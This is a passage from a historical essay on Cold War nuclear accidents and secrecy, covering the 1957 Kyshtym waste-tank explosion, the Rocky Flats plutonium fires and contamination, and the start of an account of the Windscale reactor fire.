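The explosion blew off a 160-tonne concrete lid. About 90 percent of the radioactive material fell within 5 kilometres. The other 2 million curies drifted roughly 300 kilometres north-east and settled within about eleven hours. Two-thirds of the activity came from cerium-144 and its decay product, which lose half their activity in about nine months. Strontium-90 and its decay product contributed only 5 percent, but strontium-90 takes 29 years to lose half its activity and collects in bone. It is now the main pollutant in the area, according to *Multiannual Assessment of Quality of Plantago major L. Seed Progeny*, a study of local plantains.

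Estimates of the contaminated area range from 1,000 to 23,000 square kilometres, mostly because they use different thresholds. The largest estimate includes all land with at least 0.1 curie of strontium-90 per square kilometre, about twice the worldwide background at the time. Even at this threshold, Kabakchi and his co-authors give only 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometres. The smallest estimate includes only land with over 2 curies per square kilometre, which Soviet officials considered the limit for permanent residence. Most of the 270,000 people who lived in the larger area, and who are often described as "affected", therefore lived on land below that limit.

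The authorities emptied 22 villages in three stages:

| Time after the explosion | Villages | People |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | 3 | 1,100 |
| About 250 days (June 1958) | 7 | 2,280 |
| 330 to 670 days (August 1958 to July 1959) | 12 | 8,300 |

In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the historian Brown describes a slower resettlement, with only seven villages moved by the end of 1958. Either way, the first evacuees left too late to avoid a high dose. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people from Mayak's closed city, puts the external dose at 650 to 1,300 milligrays in the villages evacuated within ten days. The dose was 50 to 270 milligrays in villages evacuated by June 1958, and less than 50 over a lifetime in those that stayed. For comparison, a sudden dose of about 4,000 milligrays kills roughly half the people who receive it without treatment.

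### How many people died

Widely repeated figures of 200 or more deaths appear to come from hearsay. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev, who brought the accident to Western attention, wrote that hundreds had died but conceded that the real figures had never been made public. A CIA file released in 1977 quoted Soviet sources who also spoke of hundreds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Another witness, the scientist Lev Tumerman, had heard in nearby towns that perhaps hundreds of people were killed or injured. He believed this because he thought the authorities could not have hidden such a disaster from local people.

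The official Soviet claim of no casualties is also suspect. The U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency also found no immediate casualties, but Brown writes that several dozen people went to hospital with radiation poisoning. In a long-term study of about 21,400 residents, researchers attributed 27 of 1,426 solid cancers, or about 2%, to the accident. These figures count cases rather than deaths. The study followed residents of the contaminated land, so it reveals little about the soldiers who cleaned up the plant or the prisoners who stayed in barracks nearby.

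### What residents were told

Villagers heard the explosion and kept harvesting while a grey rain fell. The next day, soldiers in protective suits told them to bury their crops, but nobody explained why. Whole families did the work with their bare hands. The regional press suggested that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights.

Inside the closed city, people saw the fallout and heard rumours from colleagues. About 3,000 employees gave up well-paid jobs and left in the following months. Managers spent 11 million rubles to persuade the others that the city was safe, and guards turned away contaminated vehicles at the gates. These measures worked, and some of those who had left asked to come back. Unlike the farmers outside, who were not informed and were easy to replace, plant workers could learn enough to protect themselves and were valuable enough for managers to bargain with them.

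Ignorance also weakened the protective measures. In early 1958 the authorities closed 700 square kilometres to residents and farming, and posted police to guard the area. People still grazed animals and cut hay there, because they lacked clean pasture and official information about the contamination. The most contaminated part became a nature reserve, the East Ural Reserve, open only to scientists. This conveniently let the authorities close the land without publicly stating why.

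Poor preparation also weakened the response. Mayak had no plan for a nuclear emergency, and its directors were at the circus in Moscow on the day of the explosion. The region had only one laboratory that could measure radioactivity in food, and there were no limits on that radioactivity until May 1958. Inspectors confiscated only 2 or 3 percent of a year's food and fodder. An open government with one laboratory would also have struggled, but it could have told farmers not to cut hay in the closed zone.

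### Rumours, then Medvedev

News of the accident reached the West within months, but it was badly garbled. In April 1958 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* reported a catastrophic accident during Soviet weapons tests. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper wrote about an accident at an atomic plant, and a 1962 review of nuclear incidents listed an unconfirmed reactor accident.

Medvedev, who was living in England, described the explosion in New Scientist in November 1976. He claimed that buried nuclear waste had erupted like a volcano and contaminated an area of probably more than a thousand square miles. Tumerman, who had emigrated to Israel, then described a drive from Chelyabinsk to Sverdlovsk in about 1960. He had passed road signs with instructions to drive the next 20 or 30 kilometres at top speed without stopping, and had seen nothing but the chimneys of destroyed houses. He distinguished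 what he had seen from what local people had told him about an explosion.

Both men had left the Soviet Union, and neither had worked at Mayak. Medvedev therefore looked for evidence in Soviet journals. He reasoned that if a large area was contaminated, ecologists would have studied it and mentioned its plants and animals in their papers. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee took up the idea after he visited them.

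### How ecology papers revealed the accident

Soviet ecologists had published many studies of how radioactive substances move through soil, lakes and food chains. The papers described the land as experimentally contaminated and almost never said where it was. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) records a public briefing at which Stanley Auerbach of Oak Ridge explained how his team had used at least 115 of these papers.

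The team first asked whether anyone could have contaminated the land on purpose. Some of it held 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, far more than an ecologist would need for an experiment. The contaminated area was also too large for a deliberate experiment. One study had used 21 deer, which range widely and must have come from a larger herd. The contaminated lakes covered between 4.5 and about 20 square kilometres each.

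The team located the site by comparing the trees, animals, soils and lakes described in the papers with Soviet maps of where they occurred. The combination matched only Chelyabinsk Province, which just one of the papers had named.

The mix of radioactive substances suggested that the contamination came from recent liquid waste from a plutonium plant. Fission produces strontium-90 and caesium-137 in roughly equal activities, and because both decay slowly, the ratio of strontium to caesium stays close to one for years. In the land studies it was above 100. A reactor accident would have released both, so somebody had probably removed the caesium from used fuel beforehand, or a hot chemical process had driven it off. One early lake study found mostly cerium-144, which would have largely decayed in old waste. This suggested that the material was one or two years old when it escaped.

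Auerbach also corrected Medvedev's estimate that one lake contained a billion curies of strontium-90. The Soviet Union had not had enough reactors to produce that much, and it was more than the waste tanks held after some 25 years of production at Hanford, the American plutonium complex in Washington State. The Oak Ridge estimate was about a thousand times lower.

In *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) and a 1980 article in *Science*, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach argued that fission wastes had been released accidentally. In the *Science* article, they suggested that damaged cooling had let the waste overheat until either nitrogen salts reacted with organic material such as acetates or ammonium nitrate exploded. The first explanation was very close to what had happened, though they dated the accident a little late, to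 the winter of 1957–58, and assumed a tank several times too large. Kabakchi and colleagues later judged that the Western reconstructions had captured the essence of the accident.

Soviet papers left out the place and cause of the contamination, but they would have had little scientific value without naming the animals and isotopes. Readers could infer an explosion from those details, but not the decisions that led to it, such as the plant staff turning off the cooling a year earlier.

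### The objections from Los Alamos

Other American experts were unconvinced. In *Science* in 1979, William Stratton and colleagues argued that a steam explosion in a tank was very unlikely, since engineers could predict the heat from fission products and make the cooling highly reliable. They proposed that the contamination was fallout from weapons tests, although the Soviet test site at Novaya Zemlya lay more than a thousand miles to the north. They also doubted that so large an area could be contaminated for over twenty years with hardly anyone discussing it.

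Danny Stillman, one of Stratton's co-authors, returned to the question in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982). This Los Alamos report accepted that the land was contaminated but completely rejected a waste accident as the cause. It attributed the contamination to years of careless practices, including releases of radioactive cooling water into the Techa River, of acid fumes from the plant's chimney, and perhaps of dust from a dried-out waste pond.

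Some of this was right. Mayak discharged over 100 petabecquerels (about 2.7 million curies) into the Techa between 1949 and 1956, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. That is more than the explosion's cloud carried away. In 1967 wind scattered dried sediment from Lake Karachay, an open waste store at Mayak, much as Soran and Stillman had imagined. They even allowed that ammonium nitrate and a solvent might have exploded in a dry pond. But none of this ruled out a tank explosion, and they had no good evidence against one.

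They wrote the report at the request of the Department of Energy, which owned Hanford's tanks, and noted that Medvedev's claims had major implications for American waste disposal. The department therefore had an interest in the answer. However, Oak Ridge, another of the department's laboratories, had published the opposite conclusion. The doubts about Medvedev may owe less to the department's interest than to an assumption that Stratton's group had made openly, that engineers who could cool a tank reliably would do so.

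The Soviet government admitted the explosion in June 1989. The official news agency Tass mentioned it in a short report on a local dispute over a new nuclear power station, according to the Deseret News' *USSR Admits '57 N-Blast at Weapons Plant*. A deputy minister, Boris Nikipelov, had described the accident at a press conference in Chelyabinsk. Soviet specialists prepared the IAEA's *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals* in response to international concern.

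### What the CIA knew

The CIA heard about careless waste handling at Mayak before it heard about the explosion. German scientists who had worked nearby told interviewers in 1954 and 1955 that guards delivered highly radioactive "pile soup" in one-litre steel canisters, some of which leaked. Burr found in the agency's reports that the scientists had seen no protective measures.

The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, summarises some of the later reports. In May 1958 the agency recorded that Soviet visitors and employees at the Brussels world's fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk Province that spring. They said the explosion was widely known in the Soviet Union and that scores of people were believed to have died. They had the place right but the date and type of explosion wrong. Another source described a film in which a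 20-megaton bomb destroyed a specially built city and left only its subway intact. An analyst would have had good reason to distrust these reports.

The Environment & Society Portal repeats a common claim that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the explosion by 1960, and that the agency kept what it knew secret to protect the nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford.

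Some CIA officials do not seem to have had a clear picture of the explosion even in 1978, two decades after it happened. In October of that year, the agency's Nuclear Intelligence Panel suggested publishing an unclassified account to counter press stories it considered exaggerated. The officials who advised against this, in the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), accepted that Medvedev was writing about a real accident, but called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event".

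According to the memorandum, the CIA stayed silent because nobody was pressing it to publish and because Americans were arguing so intensely about nuclear power and waste that it might "get caught in the middle". This confirms that the domestic debate influenced the decision. It does not show that the agency was shielding the industry, because the account it withheld would have made waste storage look safer.

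One partly censored memorandum is not enough to explain why the agency stayed silent for twenty years. In the earlier years, protecting informants could have been a sufficient reason, and nobody outside the agency was asking about the accident. By late 1978, the agency had released some of its raw reports under the Freedom of Information Act, so it was withholding its own assessment of the accident rather than everything it knew about it.

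### Whether Hanford could have used the warning

Hanford's operators could most obviously have used the information. Between 1944 and 1964 they acquired 149 single-walled steel tanks for radioactive waste. The largest held a million gallons, over twelve times as much as the tank at Mayak. The operators already understood decay heat, and the dangers of nitrates were publicly known. Auerbach gave the commissioners the example of Texas City, which was devastated in 1947 when a cargo of ammonium nitrate exploded.

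An honest Soviet report would have shown that stored waste could explode and that trained staff might leave a tank uncooled for a year. This was direct evidence against the confidence in cooling systems that Stratton's group expressed in 1979, but the Soviet government kept it from foreign engineers for more than two decades.

American classification may have made the problem worse. At the 1979 briefing, Commissioner John Ahearne asked whether Auerbach had seen secret intelligence on the accident. Auerbach called this a very difficult question, but said his presentation used only public material. When Ahearne asked whether access to the intelligence would help the commission, Auerbach replied that he could not judge. The commission responsible for the safety of American civil reactors was learning about a waste explosion from a scientist who could not freely discuss what else the government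 knew. Given the CIA's disbelief, though, the secret files might have misled the commissioners.

After 1980 secrecy was no longer the main obstacle, because anyone at Hanford could read in *Science* that overheated nitrate waste had probably exploded in the Urals. Two years later, however, Los Alamos concluded in a report for the Department of Energy that no such accident had occurred. The department lost that excuse for ignoring the danger when the Soviet Union admitted the explosion. In 1990 Congress ordered the department to identify Hanford tanks that might release waste because of uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. The timing suggests that the news from the Urals may have helped prompt the order, but what engineers were learning about Hanford's own waste could have been enough.

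## Rocky Flats: fires, contamination and a sealed investigation

Eighteen days before the tank exploded at Mayak, plutonium caught fire at Rocky Flats, an American weapons plant 16 miles north-west of downtown Denver. From 1952 to 1989 its workers cast and machined plutonium into pits, the fission cores that set off hydrogen bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the plant, and Dow Chemical ran it until Rockwell International took over in 1975. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, both companies' contracts covered their costs, added a profit based on performance ratings and protected them from most financial risks.

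The *Denver Post* reported the plans for the plant in 1951, but until 1955 the public knew it only as an "atomic plant", which sounded like a source of energy. In 1957 the government still had not publicly confirmed that the plant handled plutonium, according to Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*.

### Why plutonium burns

Plutonium metal gives off heat when it reacts with oxygen. Chips and turnings have a large surface area for their weight, so they can heat themselves until they ignite. In *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire*, the fire-protection engineer Campbell (2022) describes plutonium as burning slowly, without flames or gases. By his figures, a gram of plutonium gives off less than a quarter as much heat when burned as a gram of Plexiglas.

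The plastic mattered because the plant used a lot of Plexiglas in its gloveboxes, the ventilated cabinets with gloves fixed in the walls where workers handled plutonium. Glass gloveboxes were hard to make airtight without breaking the glass. From 1955 to March 1971, the plant reported 374 fires in its plutonium areas, about two a month, though many involved only a few chips or turnings.

Using water on a plutonium fire can start an accidental chain reaction, just as water can in the enriched uranium at Oak Ridge. This is called a criticality, and the burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby. Partly for this reason, Building 71, where the first large fire broke out, had no sprinklers, no water pipes for hoses and no floor drains.

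### The fire of September 1957

According to the Department of Energy's *The September 1957 Rocky Flats Fire*, a guide to the surviving records, the fire began in a temporary workshop. Engineers had designed Building 71 for one crystal form of plutonium, and planners were preparing a new building for a more reactive form. Rather than wait for the new building, Dow fitted out Room 180 for the work, with gloveboxes made largely of Plexiglas.

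At 10:10 p.m. on 11 September, two guards smelled burning rubber and found flames 18 inches high at a glovebox. Firefighters arrived within minutes but spent another ten putting on protective clothing and arguing about whether to use water. A fire lieutenant wanted to, but a production supervisor and a radiation-safety specialist refused because they feared it would start a nuclear chain reaction. When carbon dioxide extinguishers failed, the firefighters used water, which put out the fire in the room without starting a chain reaction.

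By then the fire had probably reached the exhaust filters. Staff had turned the fans to high speed to clear the smoke, but this drew unburned gases through the ducts to a bank of 620 flammable filters. Minutes after the fire in Room 180 was out, the exhaust system exploded. Heat detectors at the filters should have sounded an alarm and stopped the fans, but someone had blocked them to "eliminate operating difficulties". Most of the filters burned, and plutonium escaped with the smoke. Firefighters took thirteen hours to put everything out.

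Before the accident, officials at the Commission and the plant had worried about burning plutonium and flammable filters. But the staff of Building 71 had dealt with a fire in 1955 and a chemical explosion in June 1957 without sprinklers. These events were precursors, smaller events that showed the mechanism of the later accident. They should have alarmed people but seem to have reassured them.

Newspapers reported the fire. Campbell cites a story from Youngstown, Ohio, that put the damage at $50,000, about a sixteenth of the final figure of $818,600. But according to Albright and O'Neill, nobody told the public or Colorado's government that a large amount of plutonium had escaped.

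Officials may not have known how much plutonium had escaped, because nobody was monitoring outdoor air specifically for it. Within weeks, the plant's director of health physics decided that the contamination was "for all practical purposes" negligible, although his monitors had suspected plutonium at three places outside the site. A public warning would have revealed that the plant handled plutonium, so officials had a security reason to keep quiet as well as the usual wish to avoid embarrassment.

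Dow officials and a fire engineer from the Commission investigated the accident, so everyone on the committee worked for the plant's operator or its owner. They still made sensible recommendations. The Department of Energy lists an issue of the Commission's *Serious Accidents* series, dated 27 November 1957, among the records of the fire. The defects had been found and recorded, and the Commission knew about them.

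### The fire of May 1969

The second large fire started in Building 776 on Mother's Day, 11 May 1969. Building 776 and the adjoining Building 777 were essentially one large room, with connected rows of gloveboxes and almost no fire breaks, according to the Department of Energy's *Spontaneous Heating and Pyrophoricity* (1994).

An earlier safety measure helped cause the fire. Workers had been receiving too much radiation, so in 1968 the plant spent $3.5 million on shielding and installed about 1.17 million pounds of Plexiglas and Benelex, a dense wood-fibre board. The shielding reduced their exposure, but the plant also used these materials to build a storage container for uncovered 1.5-kilogram briquettes of pressed plutonium chips. The container made the heat detector useless and may have kept in enough heat for a briquette to ignite. The fire had been burning for a long time when the alarm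 went off, although guards and engineers had walked through the area ten minutes earlier.

Firefighters were under orders to be extremely careful with water. They first tried carbon dioxide, which failed as it had in 1957, and after seven minutes their captain turned to water. The fire spread along the conveyor between the gloveboxes and reached Building 777 within 25 minutes, and 33 firefighters and guards took nearly six hours to bring it under control. The water did not cause a criticality. Campbell gives several reasons, such as the use of fine spray and a crust that the water formed on the burning metal, but concludes that the crew was lucky. One firefighter inhaled a significant amount of plutonium. The fire cost about $26 million, more than any previous industrial accident in the United States.

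Comparing the investigators' recommendations of 1957 with the state of the building in 1969 shows how little the plant had changed:

| Recommendation in 1957 | Building 776/777 in 1969 |
|---|---|
| Remove flammable materials from gloveboxes. | Plexiglas windows supplied about half the heat of the fire, and plutonium less than 5 percent. |
| Use flame-resistant filters. | The plant had installed them, and most survived. |
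| Separate plutonium storage from production. | Workers stored briquettes in the production gloveboxes. |
| Improve the sprinklers. | Installation was still under way, and only the second-floor sprinklers worked. |

The Commission's investigators credited the surviving filters, the intact roof and a ventilation system that kept running with limiting the release. The plant could therefore learn from the first fire when it chose to. The other changes were more disruptive. Buildings 776 and 777 were completed in 1957, and replacing their gloveboxes would have meant stopping work there. The Commission did not require sprinklers, because it had worried since the first fire that water might damage the filters, but the building also fell short of the minimum fire standards the Commission did set.

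The investigators also found that Rocky Flats had fire experts who advised managers on request, but no central safety organisation responsible for evaluating the whole plant. Albright and O'Neill quote an interview from the investigation in which the official in charge of emergency planning for nuclear accidents said he needed no plan for damage off the site, because serious contamination there was impossible. If it were possible, he added, the plant should not be where it was. During the fire, nobody set up roadblocks outside the plant or contacted the local authorities, who heard about it later.

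In October 1970 General Edward Giller, the Commission's director of military applications, contradicted this view before a House subcommittee. He said the fire could have contaminated "hundreds of square miles" and cost an astronomical sum to clean up if the firefighters had not contained it. He doubted that they could have contained a slightly bigger one. Giller had little reason to exaggerate the dangers of his own agency's plant, unless he wanted money for repairs. The journalist Len Ackland, who wrote a history of Rocky Flats, told High Country News that a fire through the roof would have been a "Chernobyl-type disaster". That comparison is loose, because a burning reactor releases a different mixture of substances.

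The quantities support Giller. The area where the fire began held about 1,400 kilograms of plutonium, and less than a gram escaped from the building. If one part in a thousand had escaped, the release would have been 1.4 kilograms, several times as much as in 1957.

### The leaking drums and Martell's samples

Plutonium also escaped more slowly, from leaking waste drums. From 1958 workers stored drums of plutonium-contaminated cutting oil outdoors in the south-east corner of the site, where the number eventually exceeded 3,500. The Department of Energy dates the discovery of a leak to 1959. In 1967 staff found that the drums were leaking on a large scale and that wind had spread the contaminated soil. The plant removed the drums and in 1969 covered the ground with gravel and asphalt. Removing the drums disturbed the soil, which made the problem worse for a time. The *Historical Public Exposures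 Studies on Rocky Flats Phase II* reports that the largest releases into the air came in 1968 and 1969.

Officials did not admit the leak until 1970, after outsiders had investigated the 1969 fire. Edward Martell, who had observed bomb tests in the Pacific as an Army radiation specialist, wanted to know whether the fire had released plutonium. He and Stuart Poet sampled the surface soil around the plant and found far more plutonium off the site than the plant's measured emissions could explain (Geesamen, 1972). The findings went by letter to Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, on 13 January 1970, and the Colorado Committee on Environmental Information announced them to the press on 24 February.

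The Atomic Energy Commission quickly sent weather specialists to the area in late January, and in the week of 9 February two scientists from its Health and Safety Laboratory in New York, Krey and Hardy, began to collect soil. The Commission's *Plutonium in Soil Around the Rocky Flats Plant* (1970) describes how they sampled 33 sites up to 40 miles away. They dug 20 centimetres down to collect all the plutonium that had settled at each spot, using chisels where the ground was too rocky for coring tools. Laboratories then extracted the plutonium with acid and measured its radiation. To check this method, they completely dissolved some of the Rocky Flats samples, and the results of the two methods differed by 13 percent on average.

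Outside the plant, Krey and Hardy found up to 2,000 millicuries of plutonium per square kilometre. They estimated that fallout from weapons tests had left about 1.5, so the worst spot had roughly 1,300 times the fallout level. This agrees with the independent scientists' results. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *A September 11th Catastrophe You've Probably Never Heard About* puts those at 400 to 1,500 times the background. The concentrations fell quickly with distance. Clear traces extended about 8 miles east and south-east, and the land between the plant and that boundary held 2.6 curies of plutonium, or about 40 grams.

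Martell was right about the plutonium, but the fire was not its main source. On the day of the 1969 fire, the wind blew mostly from the north-north-east and would have carried smoke south-south-west, but the contamination lay to the east, in the direction of the prevailing winds. Krey and Hardy concluded that most of it had probably come from the drums. They also dated the first detected leak to 1964, five years later than the department's chronology did. Whichever date is correct, the plant had known about the leaks for years. Officials then conceded this, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

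Martell and Poet made this discovery without a clearance, using only a laboratory and soil from outside the fence, much as the Oak Ridge ecologists used only Soviet journals. Colorado's health department also needed no clearance in 1973 to find tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the drinking-water reservoir of Broomfield, a nearby town. According to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship's *Public Awareness and Resistance to Rocky Flats (1970-1989)*, an activist's history, the Commission and Dow denied for months that the plant was responsible. The Commission then traced the tritium to material that its own Livermore laboratory had sent to Rocky Flats. The health department had not told the public either, and the governor finally did.

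### The raid and the grand jury

On 6 June 1989 the FBI agent Jon Lipsky arrived at Rocky Flats for what the staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism. *Fifty for 150* (Young, 2026) recounts that dozens of investigators from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency were waiting to search the plant. This was the FBI's first raid on another federal agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the agents had obtained their warrant with an affidavit of more than 100 pages, which accused officials and employees of illegally dumping hazardous waste into streams and altering documents. The warrant also alleged that Rockwell and federal officials had falsely claimed to comply with environmental law between 1980 and 1988.

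Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten counts, including violations of the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Nobody proved the allegations that the plant had illegally burned plutonium waste or that officials had committed fraud. According to High Country News' *Toxic waste, tainted justice*, prosecutors cited a lack of evidence, did not pursue fraud charges against department officials or Rockwell executives, and said the plant's operations had created no hazards outside the site.

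Some of the grand jurors disagreed. The 23 Colorado citizens on the panel had met for almost three years to decide whether anyone should face criminal charges. They wrote their own report, which Judge Sherman Finesilver refused to publish in full. In *The Ambushed Grand Jury* (2004), the foreman, Wes McKinley, and the lawyer Caron Balkany claimed that whistleblowers had confirmed the plutonium burning, that experts had described extensive contamination inside and outside the plant, and that the Justice Department had protected Rockwell and the government.

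McKinley heard testimony that the public has not, so his account deserves some weight. But a grand jury usually hears only the prosecution's evidence, and defence lawyers can't cross-examine the witnesses. A trial would have tested the testimony, but the guilty plea meant there wasn't one, so the allegations have been neither proved nor refuted.

The report was sealed under grand jury secrecy rules, not because it was classified. These rules also apply in ordinary American criminal cases, partly to protect witnesses and people whom the jury never charges, and a court can punish a juror who breaks them. At Rocky Flats, the rules had the same practical effect as classification because they kept citizens from judging how their government had handled a case against one of its own plants.

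### How much harm the plant did

The raid helped bring about a study of what the plant had released and how this had affected its neighbours. The Department of Energy paid for it, Colorado's health department administered it, and a panel of scientists and local residents oversaw it. Radiological Assessments Corporation (RAC) did most of the later work and produced 20 technical reports.

RAC estimated how much the plant had released over 37 years, modelled where the wind had carried it, and calculated the lifetime cancer risk for people with different habits and exposures. Its president, John Till, told High Country News that an increase in disease might be impossible to see unless researchers knew what to look for, so the team did not begin by counting cancers. The risk estimates can be no more accurate than the release estimates, and the 1957 fire was the hardest event to reconstruct.

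*Report of December 8, 1997 Workshop* (O'Neill, 1998) describes the investigator Paul Voillequé's public presentation of his draft estimate of how much plutonium escaped in the fire. Room 180 held 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium, and he thought 9 to 18 kilograms had been involved in the fire. He used experiments to estimate how much of this had become airborne, then added the plutonium already on the filters. Most of that, slightly more than 130 grams, came from four earlier incidents. The amount that escaped depended on how fast the filters failed. His median estimate was 80 grams if the main filters stayed largely intact until the explosion, 200 grams if they failed at that moment, and 240 grams if they failed five minutes earlier. In a worst case that he considered unrealistic, it was 320 grams.

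Campbell gives a much lower figure of 4 to 25 grams, but his slides are inconsistent. They also say that the 1969 fire released 0.14 to 0.9 grams, about a thousandth of the 1957 release, which would make the 1957 release hundreds of grams. The state study's estimate is more credible because its researchers explained their method and let critics question them.

The critics at the workshop reasonably doubted that one air sampler in a duct could represent all the air passing through it. Voillequé agreed, but said his method allowed for the error. They also thought he had underestimated the plutonium lying in the ducts, since workers often poked holes in the glovebox filters. Voillequé put the amount at no more than 6 grams, and considered even that too high because production in the 1950s was small. In 1990, newspapers reported that the plant's ductwork contained more than 60 pounds of plutonium.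 That figure covered the whole plant after decades of work, so it does not refute his estimate for one building in 1957, though it makes the critics' suspicion easier to understand.

RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project* identifies routine emissions, the 1957 fire and windblown soil from the drum area as the main sources of plutonium that people inhaled. Of the chemicals, the solvent carbon tetrachloride posed the highest risk. The study found that the overall risk to the public had been low. Albright and O'Neill accepted this finding, but they had a stake in it because Albright had chaired the subcommittee that reviewed the release estimates. The study left out the plant's workers, who had more reason to worry than the neighbours.

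Martell, who died before RAC finished, had objected to the kind of dose calculation such studies rely on. He argued that plutonium collects in small spots in the body, so nearby cells receive a much higher dose than the average for the organ. His biological argument is serious, but he also attributed 80 percent of all cancers to radiation, which is far outside mainstream opinion. Studies that counted cancers gave conflicting results. In 1979 a county health director, Carl Johnson, suggested that rates were higher near the plant. Two years later the Department of Energy reported lower rates among its male employees than in a national comparison group, but people with jobs are generally healthier than the general population.

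The remaining soil is still disputed. Colorado reviewed samples taken in 2019 and found them consistent with the cleanup, according to the Department of Energy's *Soil Sample Plutonium Results Near the Rocky Flats Site* (2020). In a 2024 affidavit, the chemist Michael Ketterer said strong winds were still carrying plutonium from the site into nearby neighbourhoods. A judge nevertheless allowed work on a trail there to go ahead. In June 2026, Young described continuing local opposition but reported no newer measurements.

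Even if RAC's finding of few expected cancers is right, the plant was not safe. The study estimated the effects of what escaped, and in 1969 little escaped, partly because the roof held. People who lived near Denver before 1970 were at risk of a much larger accident and did not know it, so they could not press for sprinklers, ask for an evacuation plan or decide to live elsewhere.

### Production, classification and environmental law

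Production pressure is the best explanation for the unrepaired fire hazards. Dow built the workshop in Room 180 so that weapons work would not have to wait for a proper building, and it resumed limited work in Building 71 before the end of 1957. Former workers and site experts interviewed by the CDC recalled that the plant's main goal was to make the number of pits it had promised the government. These accounts rely on memory, but the Department of Energy also writes that the arms race made weapons production a national priority. Some of the danger came from conflicts between safety measures, as with the water and the shielding, but a stronger safety organisation might have noticed the disabled heat detector in 1968.

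Classification removed outside pressure to repair these defects. The people who could have repaired them already knew about them, since the Commission and Dow had investigated the 1957 fire themselves. The role of classification is easier to establish here than at Chernobyl, because the Department of Energy declassified important information about both fires for the first time in the 1990s. Colorado's officials lacked that information in 1957, so they had no good reason to test the soil. If they had tested it, they might have found the contamination more than a decade before Martell did. The delay also weakened the later study. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, by the time of RAC's workshops, investigators thought they were increasingly unlikely to find more original records.

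Publicity alone did not fix the plant's problems either. After 1970 anyone could read about the plutonium in the soil, and in 1975 a task force appointed by Colorado's governor and a congressman recommended closing Rocky Flats. The plant operated for another fourteen years, and Rockwell committed its offences while thousands of people protested at the gates. The protesters knew about the danger but could not inspect the buildings or order repairs.

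The government long claimed that federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its nuclear weapons plants, which limited what environmental regulators could do there. Congress passed that law only in 1976, so the claim cannot explain the earlier fires or leaking drums, but it mattered in the years that followed. In 1984 a federal court rejected the claim in a case about a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, and in 1986 the Department of Energy agreed to let Colorado and the Environmental Protection Agency regulate waste at Rocky Flats. Agents arrived with a search warrant in 1989. Congress had also created an independent safety board for weapons plants by the time plutonium production stopped later that year.

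## The Windscale fire and the withheld inquiry

Eleven days after the tank exploded at Mayak, staff at Windscale, a British plutonium works on the coast of north-west England, found one of their two reactors on fire. In 1946 the United States had banned sharing atomic information, even with Britain, which had helped it build the bomb, so the British had designed the reactors largely on their own. An inquiry found the likely cause of the fire within weeks. The British government then withheld the inquiry's report for thirty years, partly because it was negotiating for access to American secrets.

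### How graphite stores energy

Each reactor, or pile, was a stack of graphite with horizontal channels for tens of thousands of uranium slugs in aluminium cans. *The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) reports that the government realised early on that it lacked a large enough piece of land. The designers chose air cooling instead of the water cooling used at Hanford. Fans drove air past the slugs and out of a chimney more than 400 feet tall.

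A neutron from fission starts with about 2 million electronvolts of energy, and about 25 electronvolts are enough to knock a carbon atom out of its place in the crystal. The neutron hits many atoms as it slows down, and those atoms hit others. Some of the displaced atoms end up wedged between their neighbours, leaving holes behind, as Ragheb (2017) explains in *Windscale Accident*. A displaced atom stores energy and releases it as heat when it drops back into a hole. This is called Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, the physicist who discovered the effect while working on the American wartime reactors.

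Hot graphite repairs much of this damage as it forms, because its atoms move more easily. The Windscale piles ran fairly cool, so the energy built up. If part of the graphite then became hotter than usual, some atoms fell back into place, and the heat they released freed others. Warming a gram of graphite by 1°C takes roughly one joule, so a sudden release of 300 joules per gram would heat it by about 300°C if none of the heat escaped.

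The staff periodically released the graphite's stored energy in a controlled way to prevent an uncontrolled release. They stopped the main airflow, ran the pile at low power until the graphite began to release its energy, and then shut down the chain reaction while the heat spread. Lord Stonehaven told the House of Lords that a pile needed this treatment every nine to twelve months (Hansard, 1957).

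### What crossed the Atlantic

Windscale's British designers did not know about Wigner energy when the pile was built, but the Americans did. Nuclear Engineering International incorrectly describes the pile as built before anyone knew about it. The 1946 ban had no exception for dangers an ally might face.

Some exchange was still permitted. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes a 1948 agreement that gave the United States more uranium and let the British receive some technical information. Exchanges about plutonium production were especially controversial in Washington, and the arrangement collapsed in 1950 after Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. A British Academy paper describes the years before 1958 as having "little or no collaboration, though some discreet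 dialogue".

At least one safety warning reached someone who could act on it. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at Harwell, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air carried radioactive material up the chimney. Leonard Owen, who chaired the piles' design committee, told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price's concern reached Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, who was about to leave for the United States. He came back convinced that the chimneys needed filters. By then the chimneys were well advanced, so the builders had to put the filters at the top. The staff of Christopher Hinton, who ran construction, called them "Cockcroft's follies".

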